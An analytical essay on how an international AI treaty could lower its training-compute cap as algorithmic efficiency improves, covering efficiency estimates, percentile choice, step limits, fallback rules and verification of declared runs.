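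If a treaty used LSTMs as its reference and updated its index from each year's largest models, the threshold would keep falling even if all research on algorithms had stopped. After five years it would be about one-eleventh of its original level.

The parties can avoid this by holding the capability level fixed, as the draft annex does. Suppose that reaching the chosen level takes 10^27 FLOP with an LSTM, 10^24 with the best method on the treaty's starting date, and 5 × 10^23 with a newer method. The gain over the LSTM rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and the gain over the starting method rises from 1 to 2. Efficiency doubles by either measure, so in principle the choice of reference algorithm does not affect the measured improvement.

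It still matters in practice. Nobody would train an LSTM with 10^27 FLOP, so the panel would have to extrapolate its performance, with all the uncertainty this brings. A method from the starting date is a much better reference because the panel can train it at the scale that the treaty limits. An annex could include a clause like this:

> The reference algorithm is [a named, openly published training recipe] available on the starting date, together with its training data. The panel measures a newer method's efficiency gain at the capability level the reference algorithm reaches with [the treaty's starting threshold] of training compute. If the treaty sets several thresholds, the panel measures the gain separately for each.

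The recipe has to be public so that both sides can check it, but the best methods on the starting date will probably be secret. If a company published one of them two years later, the panel would count an old method as new progress and lower the threshold. To limit this error, the parties could ask companies to register their methods confidentially before the starting date.

Forethought raises a more basic doubt about the factor of 3 in the MIRI draft. It argues in its notes that if most past gains came from applying scale-dependent methods to ever larger runs, the compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling more slowly than that factor implies, and a cap would remain effective for longer. It cites as part of its evidence a calculation, based on the earlier version of the MIT paper, that algorithms brought only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads this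 gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of about 13 months, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58 a year. Most of the gain came from a single invention, the transformer, so the yearly rate depends heavily on how many years of little progress the period includes.

### Public speed contests

Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible in the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants must reach a prediction error of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips and a model with about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. The organisers publish the design, training curve and time of every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to estimate algorithmic progress.

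The contest ranks entries by speed rather than FLOP, the quantity a treaty index would use. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP used for each record and found that almost all of the improvement came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips gave a speedup of only about 1.1 times, perhaps because the starting code was already highly optimised.

He calculates that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 1.61 a year since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, or about 30-fold in total. This treats the contest's starting point as equivalent to the methods of 2019, although the improvement took place during the roughly two years of the contest. Spread over those two years, it would be a factor of more than 5 a year. The longer period is probably fairer, since entrants could use ideas that other researchers had published since GPT-2.

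Some of the gain is specific to the contest. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that certain tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. The contest's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the MIT experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach attributes the gap partly to such tricks and partly to real improvements that the MIT experiments left out. A second contest, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, shows gains of similar size, so the tricks don't seem to explain most of the progress.

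The contest also keeps the training text fixed, so Gundlach estimates the effect of data from Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. These matched the originals on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Karpathy's small version needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original, and his largest needed a quarter to a third as many. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same text, and these savings include the benefit of not doing so. Including a tenfold gain for data raises the yearly factor to about 2.2, but nobody knows exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and Gundlach warns that the figure is hard to interpret.

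| Experiment | Largest runs in FLOP | What changed | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, extrapolated to large models of 2023 | 10^18 | Method | 2.1 |
| MIT, at a constant 10^18 FLOP (earlier version) | 10^18 | Method | 1.6 or 1.9, depending on the period |
| Speed contest | About 10^18 | Method | 1.6 |
| Speed contest with an estimate for data | About 10^18 | Method and data | 2.2 |
| Patel and Han | 10^19 | Method and data | 1.6 |

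These results agree with each other much more closely than the estimates from published models do. After five years, an annual factor of 1.6 would lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^22, and a factor of 2.2 would lower it to 1.9 × 10^22. However, part of the agreement reflects shared limitations, since all the experiments used small models and none included post-training. Gundlach worked on both the MIT study and the contest analysis, and he calls the match between them suspiciously close.

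Treaty members could easily verify evidence from a public contest, because anyone with eight H100s can rerun a record. An American and a Chinese laboratory could check the same entry within hours. But the runs use about a millionth of the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, and they measure prediction error instead of useful skills. An official contest at a larger scale would also reward people for finding ways to do more with less compute, which would weaken the cap it was meant to help maintain.

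### Cost and coverage of repeatable experiments

The final experiments for the MIT paper took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. A treaty would need far larger runs, but a government could easily afford them. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100-hours at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. This would cost about $1 million at $3.44 an hour, the 2024 rental price that Gundlach cites, or $2.5 million if the chips reached only 40% of the assumed speed.

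A reasonable programme might train the reference algorithm and one new method 20 times each at 10^21 FLOP, five times each at 10^22 and twice each at 10^23. The smaller runs would mainly be for tuning. One run of the reference algorithm at 10^24 FLOP would then measure the capability reached at the treaty's starting threshold. The total of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, or twice that if each side repeated everything independently. Salaries and work on failed settings would cost extra.

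The panel should do the largest reference run before the threshold first falls, because afterwards the run would exceed the new limit. The panel could keep the resulting model and compare it with models trained using later methods.

Experiments like these would show whether the gains measured at 10^18 FLOP persist at the scale of the treaty. They would also make it hard to defend an extreme figure for known methods. If both sides trained the same recipe and found a 2x gain, neither could easily argue for 1.1x or 20x. Careless tuning would remain a problem, but each side could try to improve the other's settings, and the best result for each method would count.

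They would be less informative about why Scher's estimates are so much higher. His figures include distillation and reasoning models, which the existing experiments leave out. The panel could test distillation with openly released teacher models. Reinforcement learning is harder to test with little compute, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward its successes. According to Forethought, reinforcement learning seems to work poorly or not at all below a certain scale, though nobody has measured how its gain varies with compute. Runs of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP should be large enough to begin testing it.

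Small experiments also miss methods for handling long texts. The MIT team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Patel and Han on 2,048. Byrnes thinks innovations for longer passages have probably been very important, although he doesn't know how to quantify their effect. The panel would have to include long documents in the reference tasks and train on passages of realistic length.

Secret methods are the hardest to cover. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that every leading company regularly finds efficiency improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. If a company had one secret 10-fold improvement and two 2-fold ones, and their gains multiplied fully, its training run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP that used public methods. Companies also hold private training data, which outsiders can't reproduce even if they know the algorithm.

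An index based only on public recipes would therefore give a lower bound on the efficiency gain, and the threshold would be too high. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see which methods companies use in monitored runs and ask for a retest, but a company would have to let the panel use its code and data. Neither government is likely to hand its companies' best methods to the other. The panel might instead have a company retrain its own model under observation and report only the compute used and the score. This would protect the method, but the other side couldn't repeat the experiment.

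## Turning an uncertain estimate into a threshold

Suppose a treaty starts with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and lowers it for two years in line with measured efficiency. Studies of published models give estimates of the annual efficiency gain that include factors of 3, 6, 20 and 60, and these lead to very different caps.

| Annual factor | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
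|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.7 |

The last column is ln 1,000 / ln(annual factor), because the cap has to fall a thousandfold to reach 10^22. After two years, the highest cap is 400 times the lowest. At the chip speed and rental price used above for the retraining experiments, the largest run allowed would cost about $1.1 million under the highest cap and about $3,000 under the lowest.

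### Why the cap needs a floor

The MIRI draft starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a level the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't break the rules by accident. If the cap fell below that level, the treaty would ban runs that nobody has to declare. The parties could lower the monitoring level too, but the groups of 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

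A floor could therefore be the speed of the largest unmonitored group of chips multiplied by the longest time its owner could plausibly hide a training run. For 16 H100s and 90 days, that gives about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap would reach this floor after 4 years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, 2.5 years at a factor of 6, 1.5 years at 20 and just over a year at 60.

The floor only marks the point below which inspectors can't enforce the cap. Methods would keep improving after the cap stopped falling, so at an annual factor of 6, a training run at the floor would match one that needed six times as much compute a year earlier. Scher and colleagues warned that consumer hardware may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on compute to be unworkable by then.

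To postpone that point, the parties would have to shrink the groups of chips they leave unmonitored or slow research on algorithms. Both take time to negotiate, so the treaty could require talks to begin when the cap comes within a factor of 10 of the floor. The parties would then have about two years if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, but less than seven months if it grows by a factor of 60.

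### Which point of the range to use

An efficiency estimate comes with a range, and the parties need a single number from it. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the parties underestimate progress, the cap stays too high and may allow a dangerous model. If they overestimate it, the cap falls too far and blocks useful work.

Suppose a cap that is ten times too high does four times as much harm as one that is ten times too low, and that the harm grows in proportion to the error on a logarithmic scale. Let x be the logarithm of the efficiency gain that the parties assume, and F(x) the probability that the true value is lower. If they raise x slightly, they save 4 units of harm with probability 1 − F(x) and add 1 unit with probability F(x). They should keep raising x until the two balance:

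4 × (1 − F(x)) = F(x), so F(x) = 4/5

If a cap that is too high does four times as much harm as one that is too low, the best choice is the 80th percentile of the estimate. More generally, if it does r times as much harm, the best choice is the r / (r + 1) quantile.

Anson Ho's estimate shows how much this matters. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table is based on the assumptions that his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the same unknown factor applies in both years.

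| Cost of a cap that is too high, relative to one that is too low | Percentile | Annual factor | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20th | 3.5 | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| Equal | 50th | 10 | 10^23 |
| 4 times | 80th | 29 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 9 times | 90th | 50 | 4 × 10^21 |

Two governments could both accept Ho's range and still want caps that differ by a factor of nearly 70, if one thought setting the cap too high was four times as bad as setting it too low and the other thought the reverse. More research on efficiency wouldn't settle that disagreement.

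There are good reasons to worry more about setting the cap too high than too low. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone. Running the model would also be much harder to control than training it, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The parties could raise a cap that turned out to be too low, though they would have lost some benefits in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and favours caution even though it acknowledges that a very low threshold would sacrifice a huge amount of value.

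The ratio of 4 is an assumption, and a government that expects large economic benefits from AI, or doubts that the danger is real, will choose a lower one. Treating harm as proportional to the size of the error is also a simplification. If one particular capability would be catastrophic, the harm jumps once the cap is high enough to allow it, and the best percentile depends on how close the cap is to that point.

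A high percentile also gives the parties a reason to argue about the width of the range. If better data narrowed Ho's range to 5 to 20 with the same central figure, the 80th percentile would fall from 29 to about 16 a year, and the cap after two years would rise from 1.2 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A state that wants a higher cap would gain from opening its records to the technical panel, while one that wants a lower cap might prefer to keep the evidence poor.

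The panel should apply the percentile to the cumulative gain since the starting date. Multiplying the 80th percentiles of each year's gain would add a new safety margin every year. If the errors in different years are independent, they partly cancel, and the 80th percentile of Ho's two-year gain is about 450, compared with 830 from multiplying the yearly percentiles.

### Limiting the damage of a wrong figure

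The simplest protection is to combine several estimates. If four research groups measured the same quantity and reported 3, 6, 20 and 60, the arithmetic mean would be 22, the geometric mean 12 and the median about 11 (halfway between 6 and 20 on a logarithmic scale). If the highest estimate were 200 instead of 60, the arithmetic mean would rise to 57 and the geometric mean to 16, but the median would stay the same. The median is therefore the safest choice if one group might make a large mistake or act in bad faith. The panel should only combine estimates that use the treaty's definition, and the published estimates don't use it.

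The parties could also limit how far the cap moves in a year. Suppose efficiency truly improves by a factor of 6 each year, but the panel reports a gain of 60 after the first year and corrects its cumulative estimate to 36 after the second. Without a limit, the cap would fall from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year, a tenth of the right level, and then rise to 2.8 × 10^23. If the cap could fall by at most a factor of 10 a year, it would fall to 10^24 in the first year and 2.8 × 10^23 in the second. The error after the first year would be 1.7-fold instead of 10-fold, and the cap would not have to rise in the second.

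This protection leaves the cap too high if progress really is fast. At a true factor of 60, the cap would be 10^23 FLOP after two years, 36 times the correct level. The 80th percentile of Ho's range is a factor of 29, so a limit of 10 would override that too. The parties should therefore negotiate the step limit and the percentile together, and set the limit high enough that it blocks only extreme results. A minimum step would protect against progress that companies hide from the panel, but it would tighten the cap needlessly if progress had really stopped.

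A dead band is a range within which the cap doesn't respond to new estimates. It spares developers constant small changes and keeps the parties from arguing about them. With a dead band of 1.5, the cap would change only if the new target differed from it by more than a factor of 1.5. If efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, the cap would change at every annual update. If the panel instead reviewed the cap every two months, as Heim and Koessler suggest, it would change at every third review.

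The panel needs time to collect data, and developers need notice before a lower cap applies, so the cap will lag behind efficiency gains. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, US government bonds whose value rises with the consumer price index, have a similar delay. *Tipswatch's Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) explains that October's index determines the bonds' daily values in December. At 3% annual inflation, prices rise by only about 0.5% in two months, so the delay does little harm. AI training efficiency would rise by about 20% in two months if it grew 3-fold a year, and would double if it grew 60-fold a year.

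The next table applies a step limit of 10 a year and, separately, a six-month lag to the cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| True annual factor | Cap after two years with neither | With the step limit | With the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^22 |

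The step limit has no effect at the two lower factors, while the lag makes the cap too high in every row. The panel could compensate by projecting its estimate six months ahead, but then the cap would depend on a forecast. The safer option is to shorten the lag and allow runs already under way to finish under the cap that applied when they began.

Finally, the treaty has to specify what happens when the panel revises an old estimate. The bonds mostly avoid this problem because they use the price index before seasonal adjustment, which statisticians rarely revise. Efficiency estimates change much more. Aaron Scher's, for example, fell from about 200 to 60.

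A reasonable rule would let each published figure stand until the next update. Since the formula uses the cumulative gain, the next cap would correct the whole error in the previous one. Developers who had obeyed the old cap would not be in breach. But if the old cap turned out to be too high, waiting up to a year to correct it could allow a dangerous run, so downward corrections should apply immediately to runs that haven't started.

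An indexing clause could combine these choices as follows, with numbers that the parties would negotiate:

> (a) Each year, the panel publishes the 80th percentile of its estimate of the efficiency gain since the starting date. The target is the starting threshold divided by that figure. (b) The threshold moves to the target if the two differ by more than a factor of 1.5. It may not fall by more than a factor of 30 in a year or fall below 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. (c) A new threshold applies to training runs that begin at least three months after the panel publishes its figure. A correction that lowers the threshold applies immediately to runs that have not begun. (d) When the target first comes within a factor of 10 of the floor, the parties meet to reduce the number of chips that may remain unmonitored.

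Under Ho's range, the target in paragraph (a) would fall from 10^25 FLOP to the floor in about 16 months. A cautious index could therefore hold capability constant only briefly unless the treaty also slowed algorithmic progress or covered smaller groups of chips.

### The case for adjusting less

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to lower a threshold more slowly than efficiency grows, or even to raise it. Society is getting better at coping with capable models, and regulators may learn that models they once worried about are harmless. Better methods also let startups and academics train models that only large companies could train before. If the threshold falls too, the rules cover more of these smaller developers, and oversight costs more.

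Many models could exceed the threshold even if it doesn't change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

This argument is stronger for laws that require reports and safety tests than for a ban. The projection assumes that companies keep training larger models, which a treaty would prevent. Under a ban, the paperwork would fall mainly on developers in the monitored range below the cap. The parties could simplify approvals to ease that burden without changing the cap, but a very low cap would still rule out many harmless projects.

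Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, discuss a threshold in units such as "2023-level effective compute", which would work like an inflation-adjusted price. They object that there is no agreed way to calculate such a unit and that it would ignore changes in risk, including those due to new protective measures.

One possible compromise is to adjust for only part of the efficiency gain:

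threshold = starting threshold / (cumulative efficiency gain)^λ

With λ = 1, the cap falls as fast as efficiency improves, and with λ = 0 it never moves. With λ = 0.5, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall in two years to 3.3 × 10^24 if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 per year, and to 1.7 × 10^23 if it improved by a factor of 60. The highest and lowest caps would be 20 times apart, compared with 400 times at λ = 1, so the parties would have less reason to dispute the estimate.

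But this formula relaxes the treaty most when progress is fastest. After two years at a factor of 3, a run at the cap would match a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the starting methods. At a factor of 60, it would match one of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Society would have had the same two years to adapt in both cases, and nothing suggests that defences improve faster just because training does.

Full adjustment with a separate procedure for raising the cap seems better. If tests showed that models at the limit were safe, or if defences against a particular danger improved, the parties could agree to raise the starting threshold in the formula. They would then argue openly about risk, and the panel could keep that dispute out of its efficiency estimate.

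### The objection to compute thresholds themselves

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Aya 23 8B, a small language model, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text fairly well, but often fail to predict which practical abilities appear at a given scale.

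She also finds that governments never justified the levels they chose. President Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that many operations but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models.

Part of this objection supports indexing the cap. When a newer, smaller model beats an older, larger one, the compute needed for that capability has usually fallen, and an indexed cap would fall too. An unsigned extract from Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, replies that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern has since weakened, because OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

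Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that thresholds serve as a first filter. This reply doesn't apply to a treaty that bans every run above the cap, so her objection is more serious for the treaty drafts than for the EU's AI Act.

The best argument for a ban is still that capability tests may come too late. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and describes its own threshold as a gamble. Adjusting a cap with an index can keep the capability it allows roughly constant, but that doesn't make the level the parties first chose safe.

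Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically. She cites a dollar limit that rises with prices in US consumer credit rules, and the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income. For AI, she suggests examining the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by compute and several measures of risk.

Such a ranking could help a regulator decide which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. Some models are always in the top 5%, even if all models are harmless. If a treaty banned those models, the next year's best would be weaker, but the rule would still ban the top 5%. And if every model became more dangerous at the same rate, the rule would still allow 95% of them. Hooker's several measures of risk could instead serve as an additional check on monitored runs.

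*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference computation might also make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference computation might waste most of it without substantial research on how to use it. The parties could extend the cap to cover inference, but the same model would then be legal or illegal depending on how someone ran it. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference computation might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This is a plausible partial answer, but it becomes weaker as models need less computation to perform well.

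### When the parties cannot agree on a figure

An indexed treaty needs a rule for years in which the panel produces no figure or the parties reject its figure. The treaty could follow a preset schedule, keep applying the last agreed rate, or freeze the cap until negotiations succeed.

When price data are missing, US inflation-linked bonds use the last available inflation rate. In October 2025, a 43-day government shutdown stopped the US from collecting price data. NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* explains that the Treasury converts the most recent 12-month change in prices to a monthly rate and applies it to the previous month's index. The result was a monthly increase of 0.25%. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) announced an index number of 325.604 for October. The Star's *US govt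 shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround* (2025) had reported that this would be the first time the Treasury took this step since the bonds' launch in 1997, in a market worth $2.1 trillion.

The rule worked because the government had written it long before it was needed. A different rule for inflation swaps, private contracts linked to the same prices, gave 325.174, according to The Dallas Express. The two values differ by only 0.13%, but a treaty should still use the same fallback for all its thresholds.

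Suppose the parties to the example treaty agree on a factor of 6 in the first year, which lowers the cap to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and fail to agree in the second. The table compares the three options when the true second-year factor is 2 and when it is 20.

| Fallback in the second year | Cap after two years | If the true factor was 2 | If the true factor was 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset factor of 3 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 times too low | 6.7 times too high |
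| Last agreed factor of 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3 times too low | 3.3 times too high |
| Frozen cap | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2 times too high | 20 times too high |

The frozen cap is too high in both cases, and it has the same weakness as the veto in the MIRI draft. Regular reviews would help a little. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so. They also describe how US agencies can sometimes put a rule into force and collect comments afterwards. A treaty could do the same with the panel's figure, so a dispute wouldn't delay the new cap.

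The last agreed rate is more accurate as long as progress stays steady, but a state can benefit from blocking a new figure. In the bond market, by contrast, the missing data were a side effect of a budget dispute. If the last agreed annual factor was 3 and the true one rose to 20, a state that blocked new figures for two years would have a cap 44 times too high. A state that wanted a lower cap could block new figures after a year of unusually fast progress, so that the high rate stayed in use.

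A preset schedule is harder to manipulate because the parties choose it before they know who will benefit. It also needs no recent data, but its error grows every year it stays in force. Combining the two approaches would limit both problems. The last agreed rate could apply for up to 12 months, long enough to repair a faulty measurement or finish a delayed report. After that, the cap could fall by a preset factor of perhaps 10 a year, Ho's central estimate, until the parties accepted a new figure. A state that expected the true factor to be lower would then have a reason to settle, and one that expected it to be much higher would gain nothing by delaying.

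## Updating the estimate once training is capped

A fallback rate can cover a year or so without an accepted figure. But a treaty could make such years common, because the technical panel estimates efficiency from new models and a cap stops developers from training the largest ones. If the treaty also restricts research on algorithms, new methods will become rarer or be developed in secret.

### What the panel would lose and gain

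Without a treaty, the number of large models grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to use over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from training more of them. The panel could keep testing older models, but those tests would give no information about methods that researchers invent later.

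Developers already publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release several of the most resource-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Outsiders usually calculate training compute from these numbers. The report also says that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about compute.

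Independent researchers still produce estimates, and the United Nations University notes in its summary of the survey that these keep rising. It isn't clear how many of the leading models of 2026 have an estimate good enough for an index. Epoch AI's counts include only notable models whose compute it can estimate, so they don't show how many it leaves out. Since the most capable models are the least transparent, an index based on published figures would probably rely mainly on weaker, open models.

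A treaty could improve training records while reducing the number of models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give the technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute.

However, the range of monitored runs would shrink as the index lowered the cap. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, the range narrows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 11 after two years. If it grows by a factor of 10 a year, the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP, the bottom of the range, after two years and no monitored runs remain. The floor of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in the indexing clause above would preserve a 12-fold range, which is another reason to include a floor.

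### Would algorithms keep improving as fast?

There are two reasons to expect slower progress under a cap. If the MIT experiments are right, much of the past gain came from using scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs, and a cap stops runs from growing. Researchers also need compute to develop new methods.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined the second reason. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. He added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various limits.

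About half would have fitted within a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a hardware limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The last column of the table below converts some of his figures into time on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, at the speed its drafters assume.

| Innovation | FLOP for the experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
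|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

Barnett's limits are also stricter than a cap on individual runs, because he imagines limiting all the operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. The treaty drafts limit each training run, so a laboratory could run hundreds of experiments, each below 10^22 FLOP. In a year, 16 H100s can supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 800 times what the FlashAttention experiments used.

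If a treaty stopped large final training runs but didn't restrict research, companies might even use the freed chips for more experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

The best evidence for a slowdown is that newer innovations have taken more compute to develop. Excluding innovations that took almost none, Barnett finds that total compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels could slow progress. A group with 16 H100s would need two years to develop one innovation that takes that much compute.

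But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models, as Barnett expects. His totals also leave out unpublished failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so past innovations took more compute than the totals show. The totals don't cover post-training or the private methods of closed laboratories either.

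A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check in a few steps if they had enough chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. The limit on unmonitored clusters would hinder this kind of work more than a limit on FLOP would, but the work mostly speeds up chips, so it wouldn't enter the index anyway.

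Automated research could push the rate in the other direction. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. The MIRI draft lets people keep running models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to check that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research than to check that nobody is training a new one. They considered the problem manageable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much. Developers have released more capable models since then, and a treaty signed now would leave those in use.

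The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither gives a rate that a panel could use. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, but if half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, that need wouldn't slow them much.

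So a rate measured before the treaty could be too high or too low. Suppose the parties keep dividing the cap by 3 each year. If algorithmic progress slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, the cap will be 4 times too low after two years. If progress speeds up to a factor of 10 a year, the cap will be about 11 times too high after two years.

### Keeping the data coming

Article XIII of the MIRI draft already allows tests on models from declared training, and these are one source of new data. The technical body can also request checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the panel could count only the compute used to reach the reference level.

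Testing every monitored model thoroughly would be expensive. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $10,000 at the rental price used above, so universities and small companies could do hundreds a year. Testing a random sample would work poorly because the index depends on the most efficient model, not the average one. If five of 500 runs in a year use an unusually efficient method and the panel tests 50 models at random, it has a 59% chance of missing all five. The panel would do better to give every model a short test and then run the full reference tasks on those that score highest for their compute.

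A company that wants the cap to stay high could also use its best methods only in small, unmonitored runs and train its declared models with ordinary ones. Tests of the declared models would then understate what the company can do.

Each year, the panel could train a reference recipe and the best recipe it knows of at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. This would make it less dependent on what companies choose to train, though it could only test methods it has heard of. Repeating the reference recipe would help the panel tell a better method from a change in chips, software or test questions. The panel could stop each new run once the model reaches the reference capability, to avoid creating one more capable than the treaty is meant to allow.

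One possible source is the secure system that the MIRI draft requires each country to set up for reporting and containing accidental discoveries that fall under the research restrictions. The panel could retrain the reference recipe with each reported method and measure the gain before anyone used the method in a declared run.

Confidential reports from developers would cover more methods, but companies may not trust the confidentiality, because the draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. A company that declares its training code has to assume that the rival government will learn its contents. For the index, the panel could report only each run's counted compute and test score to both governments, while inspectors read the code on site. The draft already forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the training facility.

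The inspectors would also have to check the declared compute. Under the draft, the technical body may require chip operators to declare their workloads and may have them rerun. It could repeat the steps between two checkpoints of a training run and see whether the result matches the later one. Repeating 1% of a 10^24 FLOP run would take 16 H100s about a week. Checking a few randomly chosen segments would make it risky to declare false figures, though it wouldn't reveal an undeclared run.

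### Holding efficiency still with a list of approved techniques

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to make much of this measurement unnecessary. Its technical body would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and every run above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement, so a newer method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research. Before a run starts, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would check the code against the list, and both would have to approve in writing.

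If this worked perfectly, algorithmic efficiency would stop growing in monitored runs and the cap could stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that after a period without progress in algorithms or data quality, researchers might also be able to use scaling laws to predict what a given amount of compute can produce.

The weakest point is below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks the code. The Institute describes its approach as a gamble that secret progress won't make runs of that size dangerous. Efficiency would have to rise 100-fold for a 10^22 FLOP run to match a 10^24 FLOP run that uses the original methods, which would take 4.2 years at a factor of 3 a year, or two years at a factor of 10. A group that broke the rules by training on 16 H100s for 90 days would need only an 8-fold gain, which would take just under two years at a factor of 3. A large hidden cluster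 could exceed the cap without any new method.

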